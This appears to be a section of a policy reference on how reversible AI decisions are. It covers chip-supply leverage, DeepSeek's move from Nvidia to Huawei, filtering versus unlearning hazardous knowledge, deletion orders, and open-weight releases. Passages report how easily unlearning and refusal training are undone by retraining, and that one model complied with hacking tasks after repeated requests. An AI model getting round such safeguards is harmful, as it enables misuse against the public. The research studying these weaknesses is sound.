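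Improvements in chips strengthen the supplier's leverage. If Nvidia's chips double in speed every year and the UAE buys the same number each time, the computing power of the first four shipments will be in the ratio 1, 2, 4 and 8. The fourth would add more computing power than the first three combined. If chips improved by 50% a year, it would still add about 70% as much as the first three. A host that wants to stay near the frontier therefore depends heavily on the next delivery, however many chips it already has. But a government that only wants to run its own services may be content with the chips it has, and a threat to stop deliveries would hardly affect it.

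Critics expect the host to gain leverage as the site grows. American companies will have staff, customers and models in Abu Dhabi, so a cut-off would hurt OpenAI and Oracle as well as G42. Humain's unnamed American customer would have the same problem in Saudi Arabia. A large company that lost 200 MW could move its work elsewhere with tolerable disruption, but one that stood to lose several gigawatts might not find enough space, so it would have good reason to lobby Washington against any interruption.

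The Gulf states also have leverage that does not depend on the data centres. The Commerce Department's reasons for the July exemption included the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. In November 2026 Gulf funds were reportedly discussing investing in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Senator Warren has pointed out that the royal behind G42 bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company before the chip approvals. A State Department official rejected the suggestion that the purchase influenced the approvals, and nobody has established that it did.

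The UAE won its biggest concession in July, five months before the first buildings were finished, so the campus is unlikely to explain it. The UAE's military help and investment are more likely reasons. They also make the American threat to stop deliveries less believable, because carrying it out would upset an ally and an investor. Washington's leverage over G42 has been more effective when the company needed a specific permission by a set date than when the two governments were bargaining over many issues at once.

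American ownership would change this balance less than it may seem. TNW argues that a sale would turn a licence into a property right, since an American G42 would not have to renew its approval. But BIS could still remove the company from its list, and the Commerce Department has already restricted an American company's models within hours. Washington would lose the automatic deadline but gain direct legal authority over the owner, and the land and electricity would remain Emirati. Before 6 April, Washington also has to find a buyer acceptable to both governments for G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. If the deadline passes and BIS extends the approval without a sale or stricter monitoring, critics will have their best evidence yet that Washington finds it hard to refuse the UAE.

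## Changing how models are trained

Developers can usually change how they train their next model without asking anyone's permission. Changing a model they have already trained is much harder, because training blends everything the model has read into one set of parameters. Researchers have filtered dangerous biology out of a training set in a day and a half, but nobody has a reliable way to remove the same knowledge from a finished model. Switching to another company's chips can take years, even for a new model. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, went back to Nvidia's, and now plans to try again in 2027.

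### What ties training code to a chip

Most AI developers write their models in a general programming framework, which passes the arithmetic to the chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its hardware. CUDA comes with large libraries of ready-made code, and Nvidia has refined it for nearly two decades, according to Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*. The lowest-level routines, called kernels, each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers tune a kernel to a chip's memory and arithmetic units, so a kernel that is fast on an Nvidia chip may be slow on a Huawei chip or fail to run.

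Developers can move a model to another type of chip without rewriting all of its code. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image model that its developers trained and run entirely on Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. A single software module redirected the code's CUDA commands to the Huawei chips, so the developers didn't have to change the model files. But they had to rebuild some kernels that existed only for Nvidia's type of chip, including those for the model's "experts", sections that each process only part of the input.

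The links between chips matter as much as the kernels. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across hundreds or thousands, which have to exchange results at every step. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured how long this takes in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At first, communication took 52% of the chips' working time. Kernels for one unusual feature of DeepSeek's design took about a quarter of the rest, and spent most of that time moving data instead of calculating.

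The institute's engineers reorganised the communication, changed how the system used memory and rewrote the slowest kernels. This raised the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that went into useful arithmetic from 11.7% to 34.2%. With the original software, they would have needed almost three times as many chips to train at the same speed.

Experience with faults is harder to transfer than code. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes installing two versions of a DeepSeek model on a machine with 16 Ascend chips. When Yu split one version into two stages, a bug corrupted its output without stopping the program or producing an error message. A similar bug during training could spoil weeks of work before anyone noticed. Developers who use Nvidia chips can draw on many years of other people's solutions, and sometimes on help from Nvidia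 itself. The chairman of a US House committee on China said in January 2026 that Nvidia's technical help had made training DeepSeek's V3 model much more efficient.

### Why running a model is easier than training it

To produce an answer, a process called inference, a model passes text forward through its layers. Training also requires working backwards from each error, calculating how to adjust every parameter and combining the adjustments across all the chips. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have done well at inference but struggled with training.

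At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 1.6 terabytes of memory and would fit on 25 chips with 64 gigabytes each, like those Yu used. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also stores the latest adjustments and a running record of earlier ones. Training the same model this way would take about 26 terabytes, or 400 of the same chips, before counting intermediate results.

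Operators can also work around faults more easily when running a model than when training one, because a restart during inference loses a few answers, while a fault during training can stop thousands of chips at once. Yu wrote twelve patches for Huawei's version of a standard inference program, switched off several features meant to make it faster, and set up automatic restarts for recurring hardware faults. The model then matched or beat its reference scores on two tests of image understanding.

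### DeepSeek's move towards Huawei

DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia chips. Mugglehead recounts reports from August 2025 that the company struggled to complete a training run for R1's successor on Ascend chips and returned to Nvidia. 4o4-ai, a website that draws on The Register's coverage, blames chip quality, slow links between chips and immature software. Both accounts are second-hand, but they describe problems similar to those the Shenzhen engineers and Yu later documented.

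By April 2026, DeepSeek had used Huawei's chips for some of its training. When DeepSeek released V4, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, Baptista reported for Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) reported that it was unknown how much of the training had been done on each company's chips. An unnamed senior American official said DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export controls, but it is unclear how the official knew.

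In June a team that included Huawei and the Shenzhen institute said it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training is the later stage of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and do particular jobs. The team updated every parameter, so the chips had to do the full backward calculation. But pre-training, the first stage, needs far more computing power, and the result does not show that Ascend chips can pre-train a leading model. The 910C is also weaker than Nvidia's chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, puts its inference performance at about 60% of an H100's.

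DeepSeek's investment in Huawei's software grew quickly in the autumn. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its kernel libraries. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) explains this investment as an exchange between a developer that can't buy the computing power it needs and a chipmaker that has no leading AI developer of its own. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) reports that DeepSeek is also influencing the design of Huawei's future chips.

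In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips for its own customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other Chinese companies can now copy this work instead of repeating it. Chu (2026) says in the state-run Global Times article *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that developers had tuned most inference software for CUDA and that adapting it to Chinese chips had been slow.

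The main test of the move to Huawei's Ascend chips will be DeepSeek's next major model, V5. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report that the company intends to train it on Ascend. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) names the newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip. If V5 succeeds in 2027, the move will have taken roughly one and a half to two and a half years from the reported failure.

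DeepSeek could return to Nvidia faster than that, as it apparently did in 2025, if it could get the chips. It has trained on CUDA before, and TileLang, one of the languages it uses to write kernels, works on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Returning will become harder, though, if Huawei and DeepSeek design their chips and models to suit each other. Any CUDA code that DeepSeek's engineers stop maintaining will also become outdated.

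### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales to China often argue that the sales keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. They expect engineers who learn CUDA and build their software on it to keep buying Nvidia chips, which would strengthen American companies instead of Huawei. A September 2025 commentary in Just Security accepts that CUDA creates some lock-in but doubts that it lasts. It compares a chip to a generator, because the maker can't control how the owner uses the power and the owner can later switch to another make. It recommends renting out computing power or exporting models and applications instead, because the American supplier keeps more influence.

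DeepSeek's experience suggests that CUDA delays a move away from Nvidia by a year or more but doesn't prevent it. The company reportedly failed in its first attempt to switch and, more than a year later, may still be using Nvidia chips for some of its training. Meanwhile, it has moved much of its inference to Huawei's chips, adapted its kernels for them and plans to train its next model on them. That delay could help a policy meant to keep American developers ahead for two years, but not one that depends on permanent lock-in.

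The history of American developers also counts against permanent lock-in. Google used Nvidia chips for its early AI breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which it designs itself. Anthropic first trained Claude on Nvidia chips and has moved most of its computing to Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, though it still uses some Nvidia chips. Both companies moved even though no export control kept them from buying plenty of Nvidia chips.

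Google and Anthropic had advantages that DeepSeek lacks. Google employs the people who design its chips, and Anthropic works with two of the world's largest cloud companies. Neither depended on a chipmaker that was short of manufacturing equipment. Their experience shows that leaving CUDA is possible, but not how long it would take a Chinese company.

Anthropic also keeps an option open by having working code for three kinds of chip. If it lost one supplier, it would mainly need more capacity from the others. This requires its engineers to maintain and test several versions of their kernels. DeepSeek had no comparable alternative for training when its first attempt on Ascend failed, so it had to return to the supplier it was trying to leave.

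A shortage of chips probably explains China's demand for Nvidia products in 2026 better than CUDA does. The millions of weakened cards that Chinese companies ordered were mostly for inference, which is the easiest work to move to Chinese chips. If Huawei could make enough chips, these companies would have much less reason to buy Nvidia's. Sales to China bring in revenue during the shortage but may not make Chinese companies much more dependent on Nvidia in the long term.

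American export controls and Beijing's preference for domestic hardware both gave DeepSeek reason to stop using Nvidia's chips, so its case can't show how fast a company free to buy Nvidia's best chips would have switched.

### Three ways to keep knowledge out of a model

A developer may want to remove information from a model that is dangerous, private or under copyright. It can't delete a fact as it would delete a row from a database, because each fact affects many parameters, and changing any of those parameters can affect the model's recall of other facts.

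A developer can filter unwanted material out of the data before training a model. It can try unlearning, which means training a finished model further to suppress knowledge of that material. Or it can go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and continue from there without the material.

A checkpoint helps only if it was saved before the model saw the unwanted material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the models in *Deep Ignorance* on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens with more specialised content. If the unwanted documents appeared only in the second stage, a developer could go back to the end of the first and repeat about 9% of the training. If they were scattered throughout the training data, the developer would have to start again.

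### How easily removed knowledge comes back

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the effects of filtering training data would survive a deliberate attack. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some without documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in some versions they then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9% in the second. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general performance.

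The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 more steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still knew much less about the subject than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these wore off quickly even when the researchers continued training on ordinary Wikipedia text.

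Filtering is limited, however, because the filtered models could use a relevant passage about as well as the unfiltered one if someone put it in the question. Combining filtering with a safeguard added after training helped, but no combination withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore be much more capable on the filtered topics than its test scores suggest.

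In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared filtering and unlearning directly. They trained small models (254 million parameters) on English Wikipedia and tried four ways of removing biology knowledge. Then they measured how much biology text each model needed to train on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on the full dataset.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
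|---|---|
| Unlearning after training, with a method called RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to removable parameters | 92 million tokens |

The last method sets aside some parameters before training begins. Articles labelled as biology can change only those parameters, and the developer sets them to zero after training. Some biology from mislabelled articles still reaches the rest of the model, but less than one might expect, because the set-aside parameters tend to absorb it. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

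A developer could also use this method to make the decision reversible by keeping a copy of the removed parameters. It could then restore them within minutes, perhaps only for approved researchers. But the copy would be as sensitive as the knowledge it held, and so far the method has worked only in very small models.

Removing individual tokens from training data may work even better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medical text in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They chose medicine because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about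 one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, and token filtering was ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method.

Unlearning has improved since these experiments but still doesn't last. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, November 2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters. One standard method cut the model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Only 25 steps of retraining brought the score back to 61.0%, recovering about 85% of the loss. Das and Roy's own method changes a small group of parameters that contribute most to the unwanted ability. It slowed the recovery and did less damage to other skills, but enough retraining still brought back part of the ability.

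A low test score may not mean that unlearning changed much inside the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how sensitive a model's parameters were to different kinds of text before and after unlearning, using 12 unlearning methods on four models of up to 32 billion parameters. On one 8-billion-parameter model, three methods barely changed this sensitivity for any text. Another changed it slightly more for harmless text than for hazardous text from the same fields. A regulator who only asked the model questions would not see these differences.

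These results are a reason to leave doubtful material out of the first version of a model. If the developer later decides it was too cautious, it can train the model on the withheld text, and Shilov and colleagues' filtered models eventually caught up. A developer that includes the material and regrets it has no equally dependable way to remove what the model learned. However, if the filter also removes useful science, researchers may have to do without a capable model until the developer adds that science.

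### What developers do in practice

Some companies already filter the training data for new models. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI reused an existing filter to remove hazardous material, especially about biological threats, from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model. Anthropic researchers retrained models from scratch without information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models kept their useful abilities but lost only about a third of their advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge.

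The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering training data effective against some unwanted capabilities. It is hard to tell how thoroughly large developers do this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the documents they publish with their models often omit how much data they removed and how much computing power the filtering took. It also lists as unsolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that looks harmless. If they can, a developer might filter carefully and still have to repair the finished model.

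### The time and cost of training again

Filtering takes less computing power than training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. By a standard rule of thumb, training one of their models on the same chips would take about eight days if they ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Repeating only the second stage of training would take about 18 hours.

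Undoing a safeguard takes even less compute. The researchers' 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips. At that pace, the 25 steps that restored most of Qwen's biology score would take less than three minutes, although the two experiments used different models and settings.

Large models take much longer to retrain. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model's final training took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. That is about 57 days of continuous work on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. It pre-trained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as V3, so repeating that work could take considerably longer on the same chips.

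The developer would also have to repeat the post-training and safety tests, and could not use the chips for its next model in the meantime. This is why Ataee and Triantafillou call full retraining of modern language models "generally infeasible". But leading developers train new models regularly, and a change that can wait for the next one may cost little more than the filtering, because it doesn't require an extra training run.

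### Orders to delete models

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy a model rather than repair it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC had accused Everalbum of misleading customers about facial recognition and about what happened to their photos when they closed their accounts. The settlement order required the company to delete any models or algorithms it had developed, even in part, with users' biometric data.

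Two later settlements used the same remedy. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photos from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same.

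Deleting a model avoids the technical problem of unlearning, because nobody has to prove that a deleted model has forgotten something. Deletion is quick but very hard to reverse. If a court later found that the FTC had been wrong, the company would have to train a replacement, possibly without the original data. An agency that expects an appeal could instead let the company stop using the model and keep a sealed copy until the case ends, so that the model could be restored.

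The remedy suited these companies because they could replace their specialised systems or do without them. For a large language model, an order covering anything developed "in part" from unlawful data could force a company to delete a product used by millions of people because of a tiny fraction of the model's training text. A regulator might accept unlearning as a compromise, but the experiments suggest that it should test whether the information comes back after retraining, as well as whether the model answers questions about it.

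### How a training choice passes to later models

Developers often build a new model from an old one instead of starting with random weights. The Shenzhen team further trained DeepSeek's V4 models on operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics. One of the systems Yu tested combined the language part of V4-Flash with an image reader from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, leaving the weights of both unchanged. If DeepSeek removed a set of documents from V5's training data, systems built on V4 would still retain what V4 had learned from those documents.

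A model trained on an earlier model's output also tends to pick up the habits and mistakes in that output, even if its developer never saw the data behind them. The Shenzhen team used model-generated examples in its fine-tuning data, and many developers use distillation to train one model on another's answers. Tracing an unwanted behaviour in such a model to its source requires records of which model generated which data. Without them, a developer may filter the original documents and still bring the behaviour back through the generated text.

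Training a model on another model's answers does not pass on everything in the other model's weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed an ability in one model, then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate it. The new model learned the useful behaviour but not the suppressed ability, which copying the first model's weights would have preserved.

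The researchers turned this into a way of repairing models. They apply unlearning, partly scramble a copy of the model's weights with random noise, and train the copy to imitate the unlearned model. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing power to produce. That is still closer to the computing power needed to train a new model than to the quick adjustment that unlearning was supposed to be.

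A company can keep its old model online behind a classifier like Fable 5's while it prepares a cleaner one. The classifier blocks requests but doesn't remove the underlying knowledge from the model. When the replacement is ready, the company can retire the old model, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Neither step changes copies that outsiders have already downloaded or models they have built from those copies.

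## Publishing a model's weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can get them back. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, the model that gained users on OpenRouter during the Fable 5 suspension, in June 2026. Z.ai and the Chinese government can still decide what happens to later versions, and other governments can pressure the companies that host GLM-5.2.

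### Why nobody can recall a release

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and fills 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Downloading it takes less than three and a half hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Anyone who has a copy can pass it on, including to websites in countries that would ignore an order to remove it. Nobody has a complete list of the copies, so a government that tried to collect them could not know whether it had found them all.

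Z.ai used the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. It has no clause that lets Z.ai withdraw this permission. Other developers attach conditions, but they can enforce them only against people they can find and sue. They can sue a company that breaks the terms, but a criminal group may have no address or money within a court's reach, and a foreign intelligence service has little to fear from a copyright claim.

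Published models also lose most of their protection against misuse. Monitoring, classifiers and account bans all depend on controlling access, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often remove this behaviour with further training. When the institute tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

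A developer can't repair copies of a model after publishing its weights, so it has to look for the worst uses beforehand. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained them for harmful tasks to see how dangerous someone else could make them.

### What Z.ai or a government could still withdraw

Z.ai gave subscribers to its coding service access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June. Willison and NVIDIA's catalogue page, *GLM-5.2*, date the release of the weights to 16 June, while the analysis of OpenRouter's traffic dates it to 17 June. By 17 June OpenRouter offered the model from nine providers, almost all at the same price. NVIDIA distributes a compressed version for use worldwide, and Dell's catalogue also lists it, as *GLM-5.2-FP8*. Each host can set terms for its own service, and NVIDIA applies its trial terms to people who use the model on its servers.

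| What users have | Who could withdraw it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own hosted service | Z.ai or the Chinese government | Other hosts and private copies |
| The official download page | Z.ai or the website that carries it | Copies elsewhere |
| Hosting by other companies | Each host or its government | Hosts in other countries and private copies |
| Fixes and technical support | Z.ai | Whatever users can fix themselves |
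| Future versions | Z.ai or the Chinese government | GLM-5.2 as published |

If the United States ordered American hosting companies to stop offering GLM-5.2, many casual users would lose access within hours, because most people can't run a model of this size themselves. The full version would need 24 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. Companies with their own servers could keep using it. Large models are becoming easier to run, however. Meta says its slightly larger Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers.

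Losing future versions would matter more to most users, but outsiders might be able to make some of the improvements themselves. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and all of its gains came from further training of GLM-5.2's base model, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. A well-equipped outsider could therefore try to improve GLM-5.2 in the same way. The Shenzhen team that retrained DeepSeek's V4-Pro did comparable work on a model twice the size.

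### China's draft export rule

Beijing began considering limits on overseas access soon after GLM-5.2 came out. Officials discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Webster wrote in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), that the government wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

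On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Their announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), excludes technology already made public through open release or academic papers. Companies had to register new exports of the listed technologies from that day, while the ministries took comments on the proposal until 15 November.

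*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft covers large models that were trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, have more than 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten most capable. GLM-5.2 has far fewer than 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but Moonshot published its weights in July, and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that the draft exempts models that developers have already made open.

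China's Commerce Ministry said in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that developers would get a licence for future open releases almost as soon as they applied. It also said that serving a restricted model to foreigners through an API or an app would not count as exporting technology. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view of Fable 5 in June. Under its approach, China gives up little control, because its government can order a Chinese company to stop a hosted service at any time.

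The automatic licences are more surprising, because they give the easiest treatment to the exports that are hardest to reverse. Beijing apparently wants the influence it gains when foreigners build on Chinese models. But registration gives officials notice of a release, and if they stopped approving automatically, they could hold back a model before anyone abroad had a copy. In the week after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and obtained permission for open release, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing was keeping the supply open while making clear that it could shut it off.

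### Meta's two changes of policy

Developers can change their policy from one model to the next. Meta published its first Llama model in February 2023 and became the best-known American supporter of open release. On 8 April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier strategy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

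Safety may have been one reason to keep Muse Spark closed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found the risks acceptable for release in the company's own assistant, partly because of safeguards around the deployed model. Publishing the weights would have removed many of those safeguards. Meta also had a commercial reason, since it had spent heavily on a new research group and hoped to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

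Four months later, on 10 August, Meta returned to open models by releasing Muse Glimmer, a group of small models, and promising to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States needed open models to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, adds that Meta may have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'.

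Meta then released the weights on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model extra safety training because it would be open. The model's licence is free for many developers but limits commercial use.

Meta still keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited security and performance as the reasons. A few weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had said it was "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models without releasing them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. The two positions seem to conflict, though Zuckerberg may have meant any form of release, including hosting.

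OpenAI has also moved towards open release. After GPT-2 in 2019, it did not publish the weights of its main language models for almost six years, until gpt-oss in August 2025. It said open models would help smaller organisations and poorer countries that could not afford or adapt proprietary ones. Its strongest models remain closed. None of these changes affected the Llama and GPT-2 files that people already had.

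### Whom does withholding delay?

Keeping a model closed may achieve little if a similar one is available elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formulates this objection mathematically and compares four policies: hosting a model under the developer's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it with hardly any safeguards.

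The model has three groups of people. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign governments and organised criminals, can steal an AI model, copy it through distillation or use a foreign one. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and protect networks, often with little money. Opportunistic attackers use only what is easy to get.

A substitute is another model that is good enough for the same purpose. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate λ, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If q is how useful the model is to the group, publishing it adds an expected capability of

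q × e^(−λt).

The table sets q at 1 for everyone and assumes that opportunistic attackers never find a substitute.

| Group | Capability added after one year | Capability added after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At these rates, withholding the model delays defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop, though it delays opportunistic attackers most. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, with substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 0.82 to the adversaries' capability after a year and 0.22 to the defenders'.

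To rank the policies, Commey adds up benefits and harms over time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I.

W is the total welfare from a policy, integrated from the present into the indefinite future. The discount rate ρ gives later years less weight, b is the flow of benefits and H is the flow of harm. I is the irreversibility term, a one-time deduction for the losses expected because nobody can recall the copies. It excludes ordinary misuse, which is already in H. Commey sets the term at 0.38 for publication with safeguards, 0.52 for publication with few, and 0 for hosting. Hosting could warrant a deduction too, for example if one attack or political order disabled a service that everybody depended on.

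The simplest case is one in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Publishing with safeguards then beats hosting if

extra benefit + harm that defenders prevent − extra opportunistic misuse > ρ × extra irreversibility cost.

In Commey's baseline, publication adds 0.26 a year in benefit and 0.21 in misuse, a net gain of 0.05. With ρ at 0.35, the right-hand side is 0.35 × 0.38, or about 0.13. Defenders would therefore have to prevent at least 0.08 of harm a year for publication to be the better choice.

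That figure depends on the safeguards deterring 62% of opportunistic misuse. They might not do so for long, because one skilled person can remove them and post the altered model for everyone else. If the safeguards deterred nobody, the extra misuse would be 0.60 a year and defenders would have to prevent 0.47, more than five times as much.

With every input at its baseline value, selected early access for about 21 months ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards, and hosting ranks third. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publication with safeguards ranked first in 44% of them, early access in 31%, hosting in 18% and publication with few safeguards in 7%. When the inputs could vary more widely, hosting ranked first almost as often as publication with safeguards. These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the input ranges and nobody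 has measured the inputs.

The model also omits the option value of hosting. In the model, the developer commits to a policy at the start, so it can't host an AI system for a year, see how people misuse it and then decide whether to publish the weights. Including that option would make hosting look better.

The worked example at the start of this reference shows how option value and substitutes interact. Opening access irrevocably was worth 5, and waiting was worth 7. If other models would cause more than a sixth of the harm anyway, opening becomes the better choice. But if they would also supply the same share of the benefits, waiting is still better. An official therefore needs to know who can already get a comparable model, not only whether one exists.

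### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions, the largest 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI could have stopped before any new version, though it could not take back those it had already published. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. Moonshot calls for at least 64 accelerator chips to run the model, so many people who could download it in July still had to use it through a host.

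Extra time protects people only if defenders use it. Suppose selected defenders get a model early and put protection in place at a rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ, and publication follows after τ years. In Commey's model, the chance that the protection comes first is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With the baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. An eleven-day head start, the length of Moonshot's delay, succeeds about 7% of the time. If defenders needed two years on average and adversaries only three months, a one-year head start would succeed 11% of the time, and making it permanent would barely raise that figure.

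A staged release should therefore depend on defenders' progress, such as the number of systems they have patched, as well as on the date. The early copies also have to go to the right people, but maintainers of obscure but widely used software may be hard to identify, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

### How quickly published models lose relevance

GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models on a widely used index in mid-June. Moonshot published Kimi K3 six weeks later, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than three weeks after that. Revenue on OpenRouter moves to newer models within months. If a government's only worry is that its companies depend on a foreign model, the problem with any one release may largely go away within a year without government action, though companies can continue to depend on the developer's later models.

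A model's danger doesn't fade in the same way, because a model that can exploit a software flaw in June can still do so in December unless somebody has fixed the flaw. But the release makes less difference over time, as people who want a dangerous model can increasingly get another one. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had about the same hacking abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

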